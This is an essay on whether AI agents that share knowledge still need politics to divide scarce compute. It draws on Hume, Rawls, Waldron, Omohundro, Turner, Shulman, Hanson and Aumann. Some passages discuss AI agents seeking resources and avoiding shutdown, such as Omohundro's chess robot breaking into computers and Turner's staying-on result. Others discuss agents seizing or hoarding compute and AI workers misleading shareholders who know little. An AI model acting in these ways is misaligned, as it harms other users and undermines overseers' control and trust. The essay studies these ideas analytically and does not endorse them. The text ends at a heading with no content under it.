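# Politics among AI agents: scarce resources and divergent goals when knowledge is shared

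## What politics is and when a group needs it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Companies often start several agents from a single model. Each running copy is an instance of that model, with its own instructions and its own record of the work so far. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents need compute, or processing capacity, which can be measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Compute is a rival resource, because once one agent uses a GPU-hour, no other agent can use it. Knowledge is not rival, since an agent can copy a file to a thousand others and still have it.

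Suppose three agents must share 90 GPU-hours on one cluster overnight. One is training a fraud detector for a bank, another is simulating a molecule for a university laboratory, and the third is rendering a film sequence for a studio. Each job could use 60 hours, so total demand is twice the supply and at least two jobs will fall short. All three agents read the same logs, and they agree on what each job would gain from each extra hour. Do they need something like politics to settle on one division of the hours, or would a good calculation be enough?

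### Politics and its neighbours

Politics is the making of binding decisions for a group whose members must act under one decision but still disagree about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that political authorities give people reasons to act, not reasons to believe. An expert who tells the studio's agent that the film should wait gives it a reason to believe so. A binding decision that the film should wait obliges the agent to wait, even if it thinks the decision is wrong. The definition doesn't require fairness, so a dictator's decree also counts as politics.

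Administration is working out how best to reach a goal that nobody in the group disputes. If all three jobs belonged to one laboratory whose only goal was to screen as many molecules as possible, dividing the 90 hours would be an optimisation problem. It might be hard, but any objection to the answer would be about the arithmetic or the forecasts behind it.

The hope that politics might shrink to administration is about two centuries old. In *Socialism*, Friedrich Engels traced it to the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, who declared in 1816 that politics is the science of production. Engels found in this the idea that political rule over men would turn into "an administration of things". He adopted the idea himself, but with a condition. In a passage quoted in an account published by ABC-CLIO, he says that state interference in social relations becomes superfluous once no social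 class remains in subjection. The condition is the more important part, because it concerns opposed interests, not better information. Saint-Simon's own scheme did not meet it. As Engels describes it, manufacturers, merchants and bankers would become a kind of public official but keep a commanding and privileged position over the workers, and the bankers would direct production by regulating credit. Workers who wanted the credit to go elsewhere would have had a political dispute with these administrators.

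In a coordination problem, the parties need to match one another's choices but hardly care which choice they match on. Two agents that pass tables back and forth need a common file format, and any common format will do. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, the philosopher David Hume gave the example of two men rowing a boat together by convention, without having promised each other anything. Neither has a reason to fall out of rhythm. Politics arises when the parties favour different standards. If one format saves the first agent an hour of conversion and another saves the second agent an hour, both still prefer any common format to none, but they disagree about which to adopt.

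Voluntary exchange needs only the traders' consent. If each agent already holds 30 GPU-hours, the bank's agent can borrow ten from the studio's agent tonight and return them tomorrow without involving the laboratory's agent. But trade cannot start until somebody has settled who holds what. Hume argued that the laws of society come before property. He defined property as nothing but goods whose constant possession those laws establish, so he called it "a very gross fallacy" to use the notion of property to explain the origin of those laws. The division into 30 GPU-hours each was itself a binding decision, and the agents might well have disputed it.

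Force can also settle who gets what. An agent that shuts down the other two jobs and takes all 90 hours settles the matter without the group deciding anything. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) conceded that combat ranks claims, since some win, but denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. His illustration comes from a 1955 book in which R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play while Luke plays, and Braithwaite gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays. By the same analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. An agent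 whose own work hardly suffers when the cluster jams would have a similar advantage over its neighbours. Force and politics often occur together because groups use force to carry out political decisions, but in those cases the group has first made a decision.

### The circumstances of justice

Hume also asked why people need rules about possession, and began by sorting goods into three kinds. Nobody can take away another person's mental satisfactions. An attacker can destroy the advantages of another's body but can't use them. Only external possessions can pass from hand to hand without loss, and there are too few to satisfy everyone. Scarcity would still cause little trouble if people cared enough about one another. Hume concluded that justice arises from people's selfishness and "limited generosity" combined with the scarcity of external goods.

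Hume's later work *Of Justice* tested this by changing one condition at a time. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to call an object "mine", because an equally good one would be within reach. People already treat air and water this way where they are plentiful. If everyone cared about others' interests as much as their own, neighbours would need no boundary markers between their fields. Extreme want also makes people disregard property, as when survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owned it. Hume added that if rational creatures living among us were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment, we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, since society "supposes a degree of equality".

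GPU-hours are much like Hume's external possessions, because they lose nothing when they pass from one agent to another and there are rarely enough of them. A stored fact is more like air, because one agent can use it without leaving less for the others.

Rawls built on Hume's account and called these conditions the circumstances of justice. The objective conditions are that people live side by side, have similar enough powers that nobody can dominate the rest, and face moderate scarcity, so cooperation is worthwhile but cannot satisfy every demand. The subjective conditions are that people have different plans of life, which lead them to make conflicting claims on the same resources, and that their knowledge, memory and judgement are limited. H. L. A. Hart drew up a comparable list for law.

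Agents with complete information can still face the circumstances Rawls describes. Limited knowledge is on that full list, but his brief statement leaves it out and mentions only that people make conflicting claims to the division of advantages under moderate scarcity. These claims don't have to be selfish. Rawls observes that the ideals of saints and heroes can oppose each other as irreconcilably as any other interests. He says disputes about justice would be absent only from an association of saints who agreed on a common, clearly defined ideal. The three agents on the cluster may want nothing for themselves, but faithfully serving different principals is enough to give them conflicting claims.

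### The circumstances of politics

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron drew up a parallel list for politics in his 1999 book *Law and Disagreement*. Erman and Möller's *What is Distinctive of Political Normativity?* gives its two items: the members of a group feel a need for "a common framework or decision or course of action on some matter", and they disagree about what it should be.

Politics requires both disagreement and the need for a common decision. If everyone agreed, there would be nothing to settle. Disagreement does no harm when no common decision is needed. Waldron (2006) gives the meaning of *Hamlet* and the doctrine of transubstantiation as examples of questions that a society never has to settle. When people must act together, a settlement gives them a basis for common action while they continue to argue about the issue.

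Waldron's list does not include scarcity. Some of the disputes he has in mind are about resources, such as those over government redistribution, but others are about abortion or the meaning of religious toleration, and more goods would not resolve those. Waldron also assumes that most of the disagreement is in good faith, and quotes Rawls as saying that it is unrealistic to attribute all of it to ignorance, perversity or rivalry for gain.

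So a group can need politics even when nothing is scarce. Suppose two agents maintain one customer-service program. One acts for a company's fraud team and wants the program to keep every conversation for a year, while the other acts for the privacy office and wants it to delete every conversation at midnight. Storage is plentiful, and the agents may agree exactly on how many frauds the records would expose and how many customers would object, but the program can follow only one rule. A shortage ends when supply grows, and no amount of storage would end this dispute, so it stretches the word too far to call the rule itself scarce because there is room for only one. A group can also face scarcity without politics, as the single laboratory with 90 GPU-hours and one undisputed aim does.

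The legal scholar Alexander Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, argues that Waldron's definition is too broad because it would include a cricket team arguing over its batting order. Latham-Gambi would reserve the word "politics" for groups whose members see themselves as a public with common affairs. He also distinguishes disagreement from conflict. Two people who both intend to take the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks that he or she ought to have it, or has a right to it. By this standard, three agents that simply grab GPU-hours are not engaged in politics.

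The wider definition of politics is more useful for machines because it leaves open whether agents can form a public. Still, Latham-Gambi is right that a scramble for resources is not yet a disagreement. It becomes one when the group needs a single way to divide the resources and its members propose different divisions for everyone to follow.

Even if a group such as the three agents on the cluster needs politics, it remains open whether it should have a vote, a ruler or a lottery. Waldron argued that majority voting is the only procedure that respects everyone in the circumstances of politics. Erman and Möller reply that, on a modest reading, those circumstances are compatible with virtually every political principle. They argue that a reading strong enough to justify majority voting has to include contested ideas about equality and respect, and would then exclude most historical societies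 from politics. The philosopher David Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that a coin flip between two policies is as fair to everyone as a vote. Waldron agrees that nobody thinks a coin flip is a proper way to make political decisions, so fairness cannot be the whole reason for preferring the vote.

### Beliefs, goals and what agents know

People may disagree about what to do because they have different beliefs about what will happen, or because they have divergent interests, meaning goals that lead them to rank the possible outcomes differently even when their beliefs are the same. Beliefs and goals can each be shared or different, which gives four situations.

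| | Same goals | Different goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Same beliefs** | Administration: three agents serve one laboratory, agree on what each GPU-hour would yield, and calculate the best split. | Politics over goals alone: the agents of the bank, the laboratory and the studio agree on what each hour would yield and want different splits. |
| **Different beliefs** | Inquiry: two agents want a website back online; one blames the database, the other the network, and they run a test. | Politics over goals and facts: a sales agent and a safety agent differ on how likely a product is to leak data, and on how long a delay a lower risk is worth. |

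The borders between these cases are not perfectly sharp. If the website loses money every minute and the agents can try only one repair at a time, they need a binding choice before the test results arrive. Until then they are in Waldron's circumstances of politics, although they want the same thing. The results will settle their disagreement, but more evidence would not settle the ones at the bank, the laboratory and the studio, where the agents already agree about the evidence. The disagreement between the sales agent and the safety agent is the hardest for an outsider to classify, because an agent that favours an early launch has a reason to report a low risk, and an honest difference in forecasts can look like a tactical one.

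Agents that draw on one memory seem to belong in the row with the same beliefs. How much the memory helps them depends on whether it provides shared knowledge or common knowledge. With shared knowledge, all the agents hold the same information about the world. Common knowledge also requires that all of them know that the others hold it, and so on without end.

The difference between shared and common knowledge matters even when agents have the same goal. Suppose two agents must send their halves of a dataset to the same server, usually one in Dublin. Each receives a private notice that a server in Oslo is now faster, and neither knows that the other has received it. Both know Oslo is better, but each expects the other to use Dublin, so both send their data to Dublin. If the notice instead goes up on a board where each can see the other reading it, the fact becomes common knowledge and both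 can switch. Hume described a similar condition in his account of convention, which takes hold when a sense of common interest is "mutually express'd, and is known to both".

Common knowledge is enough to get the dataset to Oslo because both agents already wanted it on the faster server. On the cluster, the three agents could have common knowledge of every log, every forecast and one another's instructions, and still propose three different ways to divide the 90 hours. When agents share knowledge, administration is enough if they also have the same goals, but they need politics if their goals differ. Even copies of one model may have different interests, since nothing in the example prevents the agents of the bank, the laboratory and the studio from being copies.

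## Why agents built from the same model could still compete for compute

Two copies of a model can share everything they have learned without losing any of it, but a copy that gives away a processor can no longer run on it. Copies can compete only if there is something they can't all have in full and they want it divided differently.

### What agents cannot copy

Compute is the most familiar rival resource, but agents also compete for others in ordinary work. AI providers set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period. If a company's account allows 600 requests a minute and one of its agents sends 500, its other agents must share the remaining 100. Several providers introduced new caps in 2026. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), GitHub announced limits for its coding assistant Copilot in April, a month after the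 coding tool Windsurf switched to daily and weekly quotas. Write access, the permission to change a file, is also rival because two agents editing the same lines at the same time can overwrite each other's work, so one usually has to wait.

Agents can divide GPU-hours and requests in almost any proportion, and they can take turns editing a file. Control of a shared codebase is harder to divide because some decisions, such as the choice of a main programming language, bind everyone who works on it. Suppose Python would save one agent 40 hours of work and a second agent 10, while Rust would save the first 10 and the second 30. Writing half the program in each language might save each agent only 5 hours, since they would have to maintain the connections between the halves. Python saves more in total, 50 hours against 40, but the second agent can accept all these figures and still prefer Rust.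 The winner could compensate the loser, or they could toss a coin. Extra processors would not settle the disagreement, because the agents would still have to choose a language.

### Whether more supply would end the contest

More supply ends some contests over divisible resources, because some goals are satiable. The agents of the bank, the laboratory and the studio each need only 60 GPU-hours. If their cluster offered 180 hours instead of 90, all three would finish and have no use for more.

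An insatiable goal has no such stopping point. Suppose the bank wants its fraud detector to be as accurate as possible, and every doubling of training time cuts the number of missed frauds by a tenth. With 30 GPU-hours the detector misses 1,000 frauds a year, and with 60 it misses 900. After seven doublings, at 3,840 hours, it misses about 478, and an eighth would still catch 48 more. The agent will always ask for more hours, but each extra hour matters less to it. During the first doubling, an extra hour catches about three more frauds a year, but during the eighth it takes about 80 hours to catch one more. If fighting over compute has any downside for the agent, it has less reason to fight as supply grows.

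A larger supply of compute does not reduce competition between agents that each need more than the other. If two agents trade for rival firms and the faster one wins every order, the agent with 20 processors beats the agent with 10, and it would still win if both had ten times as many.

Copying agents can also bring scarcity back after supply has caught up with demand. If the cluster grows to 360 hours, the three agents with satiable goals will leave half of it idle. The bank may then start four more copies of its agent, each with 60 hours of other accounts to check, and the laboratory may start two more to simulate other molecules. The nine agents now need 540 hours, more than the cluster can supply. Total demand can keep growing even though each agent's goal is modest and finite, because nothing limits the number of agents.

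Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers a competitive market for the labor of emulations, which are software models detailed enough to behave as a particular human brain does. Owners would keep copying a skilled emulation as long as its wage exceeded the rent on its hardware, until falling wages met rising rents. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If a copy does $6 worth of work in a GPU-hour that rents for $4, its owner gains $2 an hour by running another, and will keep adding copies until higher rent or less valuable work eliminates that gain.

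The market in late 2026 looks more like this than like one close to having enough. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the price of tokens, the units in which AI services meter usage, fell by nearly 60% between May and November. Yet processor rents rose, and customers extending long leases on Hopper chips, an older Nvidia generation, accepted rates up to double what they had first paid. If customers had already had all the AI output they wanted, cheaper output would have left processors idle and brought rents down. Amazon has largely sold out its large committed cloud capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, gave an explanation close to Shulman's in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges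 ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). He said demand is limited by "how many bots we decide to spin", not by the world's population.

Nvidia and Amazon sell compute and have an interest in describing it as scarce, but rental prices support that description. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites the data firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. The article adds that some companies contract for more capacity than they need because they can't count on finding it later. Part of the measured demand is therefore precautionary, and it makes the shortage worse. Agents that expected to run short of compute could also reserve more than they need.

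### Where different goals come from

When agents share a single goal, a shortage is only a planning problem. But copies of one model can have different goals for several reasons, most obviously because they work for different principals. The bank's agent and the studio's agent may have identical weights (the numbers set during training), but their instructions favour different ways of dividing the cluster. They can disagree without either malfunctioning, because each is doing what its principal asked.

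Copies that share a principal can also receive conflicting tasks. An online shop might tell one instance to make its website faster and another to keep it from failing. Given ten spare servers, the first would use them all and the second would hold them in reserve. The shop wants both, and may even have a view about how much of one to give up for the other, but neither agent's instructions include that view. Anthropic has also studied this kind of conflict experimentally.

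Identical instructions can give agents opposed goals. If two copies of a model each receive the message "Finish your report by six", and each report needs 60 GPU-hours but only 60 are available, each copy will prefer that its own report be finished rather than the other's. They conflict because "your" is what philosophers call an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it and to whom. If the message were "See that as many of these reports as possible are finished by six", neither copy would prefer one report over the other, and they could decide by tossing a coin.

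A copy may favour itself even when its goal does not refer to it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro observed that a system can protect its goal by making copies of itself, since losing one copy then matters less. But in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he expected each copy to still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Two such copies want the same thing and differ only in whom they trust to achieve it, so they would lose this reason to compete if they could reliably inspect each other's goals. Inspection would not help the two copies with reports to finish, because each already knows exactly what the other wants.

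Separate contexts also make instances differ. An instance that has spent a week on a hospital's complaints has a different record of work from one that has spent it on a school's. Part of the difference is factual, and the two can remove it by exchanging records. The rest is in what each has come to treat as urgent. The economist Robin Hanson similarly wrote in *The Age of Em* (2016) that a new copy of an emulation has exactly the original's memories and mental habits but different experiences from then on, and that newly copied teams would quickly develop distinct cultures.

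Experience probably changes today's agents less than it would change an emulated brain. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an instance loses what it has learned when someone clears its context, unless it has saved notes. Specialised training has a more lasting effect because it alters the weights. If a company trains one copy on security reviews and another on closing sales, the two may weigh the same risk differently even under the same instructions, and clearing their contexts will not remove that difference.

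### Why agents with unlike goals want the same things

Agents with different goals need not get in each other's way. An agent that catalogues birdsong and one that balances accounts conflict only when both need the same machine. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that such conflicts will be common, because agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to do so. It also benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro called such tendencies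 "drives" and expected them to be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its best-known form in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates it into two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many personal aims, but denies that anyone who could get away with robbing a bank would therefore do it. People also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others. An agent with several goals may likewise leave a useful resource alone.

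In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of assigning value to outcomes. For example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. In 18 of them, the state worth 4 requires staying on, so an agent that wants the best final state should stay on. Compute seems to fit the same pattern. An agent with 60 GPU-hours can do everything it could do with 30, plus tasks that need more.

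Thorstad objects that a real agent acts on the values it has, while the count covers all the ways of shuffling those values. The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the states. If the single shutdown state were replaced by a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same theorem would make counting sheep the best choice under most assignments of value. Defenders could answer that a sensible agent would value all those states alike, but they would then be conceding that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

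These objections weaken forecasts of AI takeover, which are Thorstad's target, more than they weaken the claim that agents will compete for compute. Agents could compete for 90 GPU-hours even if only the first of Thorstad's two claims is true. If two agents with different tasks could both use extra hours and each asks for 60, somebody has to decide between them, however considerate they are. Thorstad's doubts are about how the losing agent would behave. Even though more compute would be useful to it, it might accept the decision and wait, or it might take the hours anyway.

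The thesis also does little to predict what an agent will ask for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds something "importantly right" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. An agent would predictably take 60 GPU-hours over 30, but it is much harder to predict whether it would take 60 hours tonight over permanent write access to a codebase. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a narrower tendency for even agents with randomly selected desires to favour choices that leave less to chance. An agent on a cluster might therefore reserve hours it may never need, as companies now do with cloud contracts.

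The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that the chess robot is a good model of AI systems. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as performing services, each in bounded time and with bounded resources. An agent given two GPU-hours to translate a contract has no reason to break into another machine for a third, and it stops when the translation is done.

If most agents are like this, their principals have less to fear from hoarding and theft. Compute is still scarce, though, because bounded demands can together exceed the supply, as those of the three jobs on the cluster do. And a translation agent's lack of any wish to multiply does little to limit demand if its owner profits from starting a thousand of them. In that case the owner has the insatiable goal, and the agents compete for compute on the owner's behalf.

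Tasks may also not stay so tightly bounded. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links skill at long tasks to goal-directed behaviour. One participant in the discussion accepts that language models don't seem to have coherent preferences over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some. That exception is large, because developers build agents by supplying such prompts and software. An agent with a month to increase a shop's sales can find a use for almost any amount of compute and will have many chances to ask for more.

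### The case that copies have one interest

People already fight over compute inside companies that nominally have one goal. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Google disagree fiercely about which projects deserve it, and that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for allocating it. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told a team that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

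In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same company to imagine a firm without such quarrels. He assumes that a firm could copy an AI worker with its skills, judgement and unwritten knowledge intact. It could then fill every management post with copies of its chief executive, so that all decisions came from one vision. The copies would also have almost the same information, because a central AI would absorb what each of them learned and they could exchange internal representations directly instead of putting their thoughts into words. Patel concludes that the firm would have no principal-agent problem, the economic term for the difficulty of getting people who act on someone else's behalf to pursue that person's interests rather than their own. If he is right, dividing compute among the copies would be only an administrative task.

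Patel is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and the weakest step in the argument is from a shared vision to a shared interest. A copy of the chief executive assigned to run the maps division has the original's judgement but a narrower job. Whether it would give up processors to the search division depends on whether it took its goal to be the firm's success or its own division's. Patel also wonders whether the firm might let departments evolve by giving more capital and compute to those that perform well. Departments that cared about keeping their compute would then tend to grow as those that didn't shrank, which would recreate the rivalry that copying was supposed to remove.

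Shulman describes how copies could keep a common goal by forming a superorganism, a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Copies made from one saved state start out with the same motives and loyalties. Their makers can check those loyalties before relying on them, through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. Experience could still change the copies' values, so in Shulman's account members agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the saved state. Shulman concludes that any number of copies could keep identical motivations and solve collective action problems without a legal system over them.

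Competition would then spread the arrangement. A superorganism can save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist this, so they would produce less from the same hardware, and superorganisms would outbid them for it.

One reader pointed out, in a comment on Hanson's reply to Shulman, that copies with the same values would still refuse to sacrifice themselves if they all held that the individual is paramount. Shulman's argument therefore needs copies that care about the group. Shulman also gives a reason why an emulation might want such copies. If emulation A makes two copies and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served when the copies care equally about each other.

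Today's agents already resemble parts of this scheme. Every instance of a model starts from the same weights, and a company can end one and start another at any time. But a reset restores only what the copies had in common before they received their tasks. The bank and the studio could restart their agents from the same saved state every hour, but each would then give its agent the same instructions as before. Neither would want an agent willing to sacrifice its task for the good of the cluster.

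The members within each of Shulman's superorganisms might need no politics, but two superorganisms would still have to negotiate a binding agreement that neither trusts the other to keep. To enforce such a treaty, Shulman proposes inspection teams made up of copies from both sides, each able to alert the wider world to a violation.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* questions whether shared values are worth the resources needed to maintain them. Successful species and organisations often achieve strong loyalty within one brain or one team, but much less across a nation. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, whereas Hanson thinks Shulman pictures them as a small file that a large system can easily store everywhere. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting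 every divergence could take a lot of work.

Shulman's remedy of frequent deletion also has a drawback, because it discards what the copies have learned. Hanson doubts that copies adapted to different tasks can easily be merged into one mind that keeps all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If a generalist scores 7 out of 10 at both accounting and design, while each of two specialists scores 10 at its own task, a firm that standardizes on the generalist gets a total of 14 instead of 20.

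Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would be enough to achieve most of the gains that Shulman describes. Before its creation, a copy could agree to start life with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for the resources it uses. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from copies of other people. Once those rights exist, extending them to dealings among copies of the same person takes little effort compared with keeping all their values aligned.

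Hanson does allow for some unity. If one intensely trained emulation supplied all the workers for a range of tasks, those workers would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a little better. Hanson also expects emulations to trust their clan, meaning all the copies of one original human, more than people now trust their families. But clans would have to maintain this trust by keeping their members from arguing or competing, and shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities.

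Neither side has measured how fast the values of copies diverge. Hanson reasons from organisms and human institutions, which could never restore a worker to the previous night's state, so he may overestimate how hard it is to reset an AI. But companies give agents lasting memories because agents that forget everything each night are less useful, and those memories may include new priorities as well as new facts. Patel expects the central AI to absorb what its specialists learn, perhaps by editing its weights directly. If firms can do that cheaply, they can have specialists and still return to one common mind, which would make Hanson's objection much weaker. Otherwise, they will have to choose between skilled agents that differ and uniform agents that are worse at their jobs.

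Hanson's alternative also leaves open who holds what before any trade. Hanson's copies accept their starting resources as a condition of being created, so whoever creates them decides what they get, and two owners who share a cluster can still disagree about that.

Patel takes back part of the essay's conclusion in a footnote to the sentence about the missing principal-agent problem. He writes there that the problem would intensify between the AI workers, who "suddenly know everything", and the outside shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. Patel also suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for the central AI's planning. The shareholders might prefer to receive some of that money themselves, but most of what they knew about whether the planning was worth the money would come from the AI that wanted to spend it.

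## What shared knowledge settles and what it leaves in dispute

When two agents disagree, the simplest explanation is that they have seen different things. A shared memory should remove that cause, and a theorem from 1976 gives the conditions under which it does.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their later estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. A prior is the probability that someone gives an event before seeing any evidence.

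In Aumann's example, two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and the other sees tails. After h heads in n tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so their estimates are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know that the coin landed heads once in two tosses, and they revise their estimates to 1/2.

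This works so quickly because each knows that the other had only one toss. Three heads in four tosses would also give an estimate of 2/3, so if neither knew how many tosses the other's estimate was based on, their estimates might still differ after the first exchange. The theorem implies that they would then keep announcing revised estimates until the two matched.

The proof averages each person's estimate over all the private observations that are consistent with what the two commonly know. The estimate is the same for every such observation, so it equals the average. That average is the probability of the event given only their common knowledge. Because the two share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so their estimates are equal.

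Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which can stand for four disks, one of which holds a missing file. Disks 1 and 4 are old. Disks 1 and 2 are in one room, and disks 3 and 4 are in another. The bank's agent knows which room the file is in, and the studio's agent has searched only disk 4. Each knows what the other was able to check.

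The file is on disk 1. The bank's agent puts the chance that it is on an old disk at 1/2. The studio's agent has three disks left and puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. The studio's agent still thinks the file could be on disk 3, and in that case the bank's agent wouldn't know the result of the search of disk 4. Once the studio's agent announces 1/3, both know that both have ruled out disk 4. If the bank's agent then repeats 1/2, the studio's agent can rule out disk 3, because the bank's agent would have dropped its estimate to zero if the file were there. The studio's agent then moves to 1/2 as well.

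Copies of one model start from identical weights, so they come closer to having a common prior than two people do, though specialised training can make their priors differ. For the theorem to apply, they must also revise their estimates correctly and trust each other to do so. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of bias. Copies have less reason to suspect each other, but they may all share the same bias, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate they agree on is correct.

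It applies only to events, such as "the simulation will finish by morning if it gets 60 GPU-hours", and not to what anyone wants. Two agents can both put the chance of that event at 80% and still want the 60 GPU-hours for different jobs.

Better information can even start a dispute. Suppose the agents of the bank, the laboratory and the studio each believe that their job needs 30 hours. They will agree to split the cluster's 90 hours equally. If the shared logs then show that each job needs 60 hours, the agents will disagree about how to divide the 90, even though they agree about how much each job needs.

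### A group that only has to communicate

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. The theory covers who should know what, who should decide what, and which decision rules work best given those arrangements.

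Suppose a laboratory has two jobs and 90 GPU-hours. Each job is equally likely to be easy, needing 30 hours, or hard, needing 60, and only the agent running it knows which. If the agents send no messages, the scheduler does best by giving one job 60 hours and the other 30. The first will certainly finish and the second has an even chance, so the laboratory can expect 1.5 finished jobs. If both agents report first, the scheduler can finish both jobs unless both are hard, which happens a quarter of the time and leaves only one finished. The expected number rises to 1.75, so the laboratory should collect the reports if the extra quarter of a job is worth more than the resources they use.

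Neither agent needs a reward for telling the truth. When both jobs are hard, the agent whose job loses has no complaint, because it wanted the largest total and got it. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied the same kind of problem with many processes. A resource manager divides supplies among the processes, and each process's manager makes a local decision under uncertainty. In one of the communication patterns they compared, the resource manager has full information but each process manager knows only about their own process.

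Team theory is the formal model of a group without politics. It assumes that the members have a common interest, so their only problem is communication. A common memory makes communication much easier, but communication does not produce the common interest that the theory assumes.

### Hayek's argument against central planning

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central planning also rested on the difficulty of communicating knowledge. Economies depend heavily on what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which trucks are travelling half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what surplus stock is in the back room. Hayek argued that no planner could collect such facts in time to use them, so the people who have them should make the decisions.

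Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case in two ways. It can turn unwritten local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and move, and it lets a central office process far more data at once. They model a headquarters and several local managers, each with an asset such as a café. The model's two most important quantities are λ, the factor by which directing the assets jointly multiplies the extra output from a manager's investment, and α, the share of that extra output the manager could achieve without headquarters.

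Once local knowledge is transferable, and if the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more in total when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of managers and K is the number of assets that headquarters can process. Take ten managers and an α of 0.2. If headquarters can process five assets, λ must exceed about 2.49. If it can process all ten, anything above about 1.24 is enough. An improvement in AI that doubled K would therefore halve the gain from coordination needed to guarantee that central ownership does better.

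The evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits the prediction, but most of that growth happened before modern AI, and it came partly from investors buying up small firms.

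Some reasons for dispersed control remain even when knowledge is shared. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to decide some things for itself, and a trading program or a drone may have only milliseconds to act. No contract can cover everything, even between machines, so somebody on the spot may need the authority to deal with surprises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect people to keep some decisions for human judges or pilots, even if that is less efficient. They think people's remaining advantages in dexterity and handling rare cases will probably shrink.

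Another reason for local ownership remains even when knowledge is shared. A manager who owns the café has an income to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, and so has more reason to invest effort in it. This is why α stays in the condition even when all local knowledge is transferable. Agents working for separate owners might need this incentive, though copies that cared only about the whole firm would not.

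Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare arrangements by their total output and use a fixed formula to divide it among the parties. This suits a question about efficiency, but it assumes an answer to the question that the bank, the laboratory and the studio dispute. A planner with perfect data could work out every possible use of their 90 hours, but somebody would still have to decide how many missed frauds a finished film is worth.

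### Who reports, and who keeps the record

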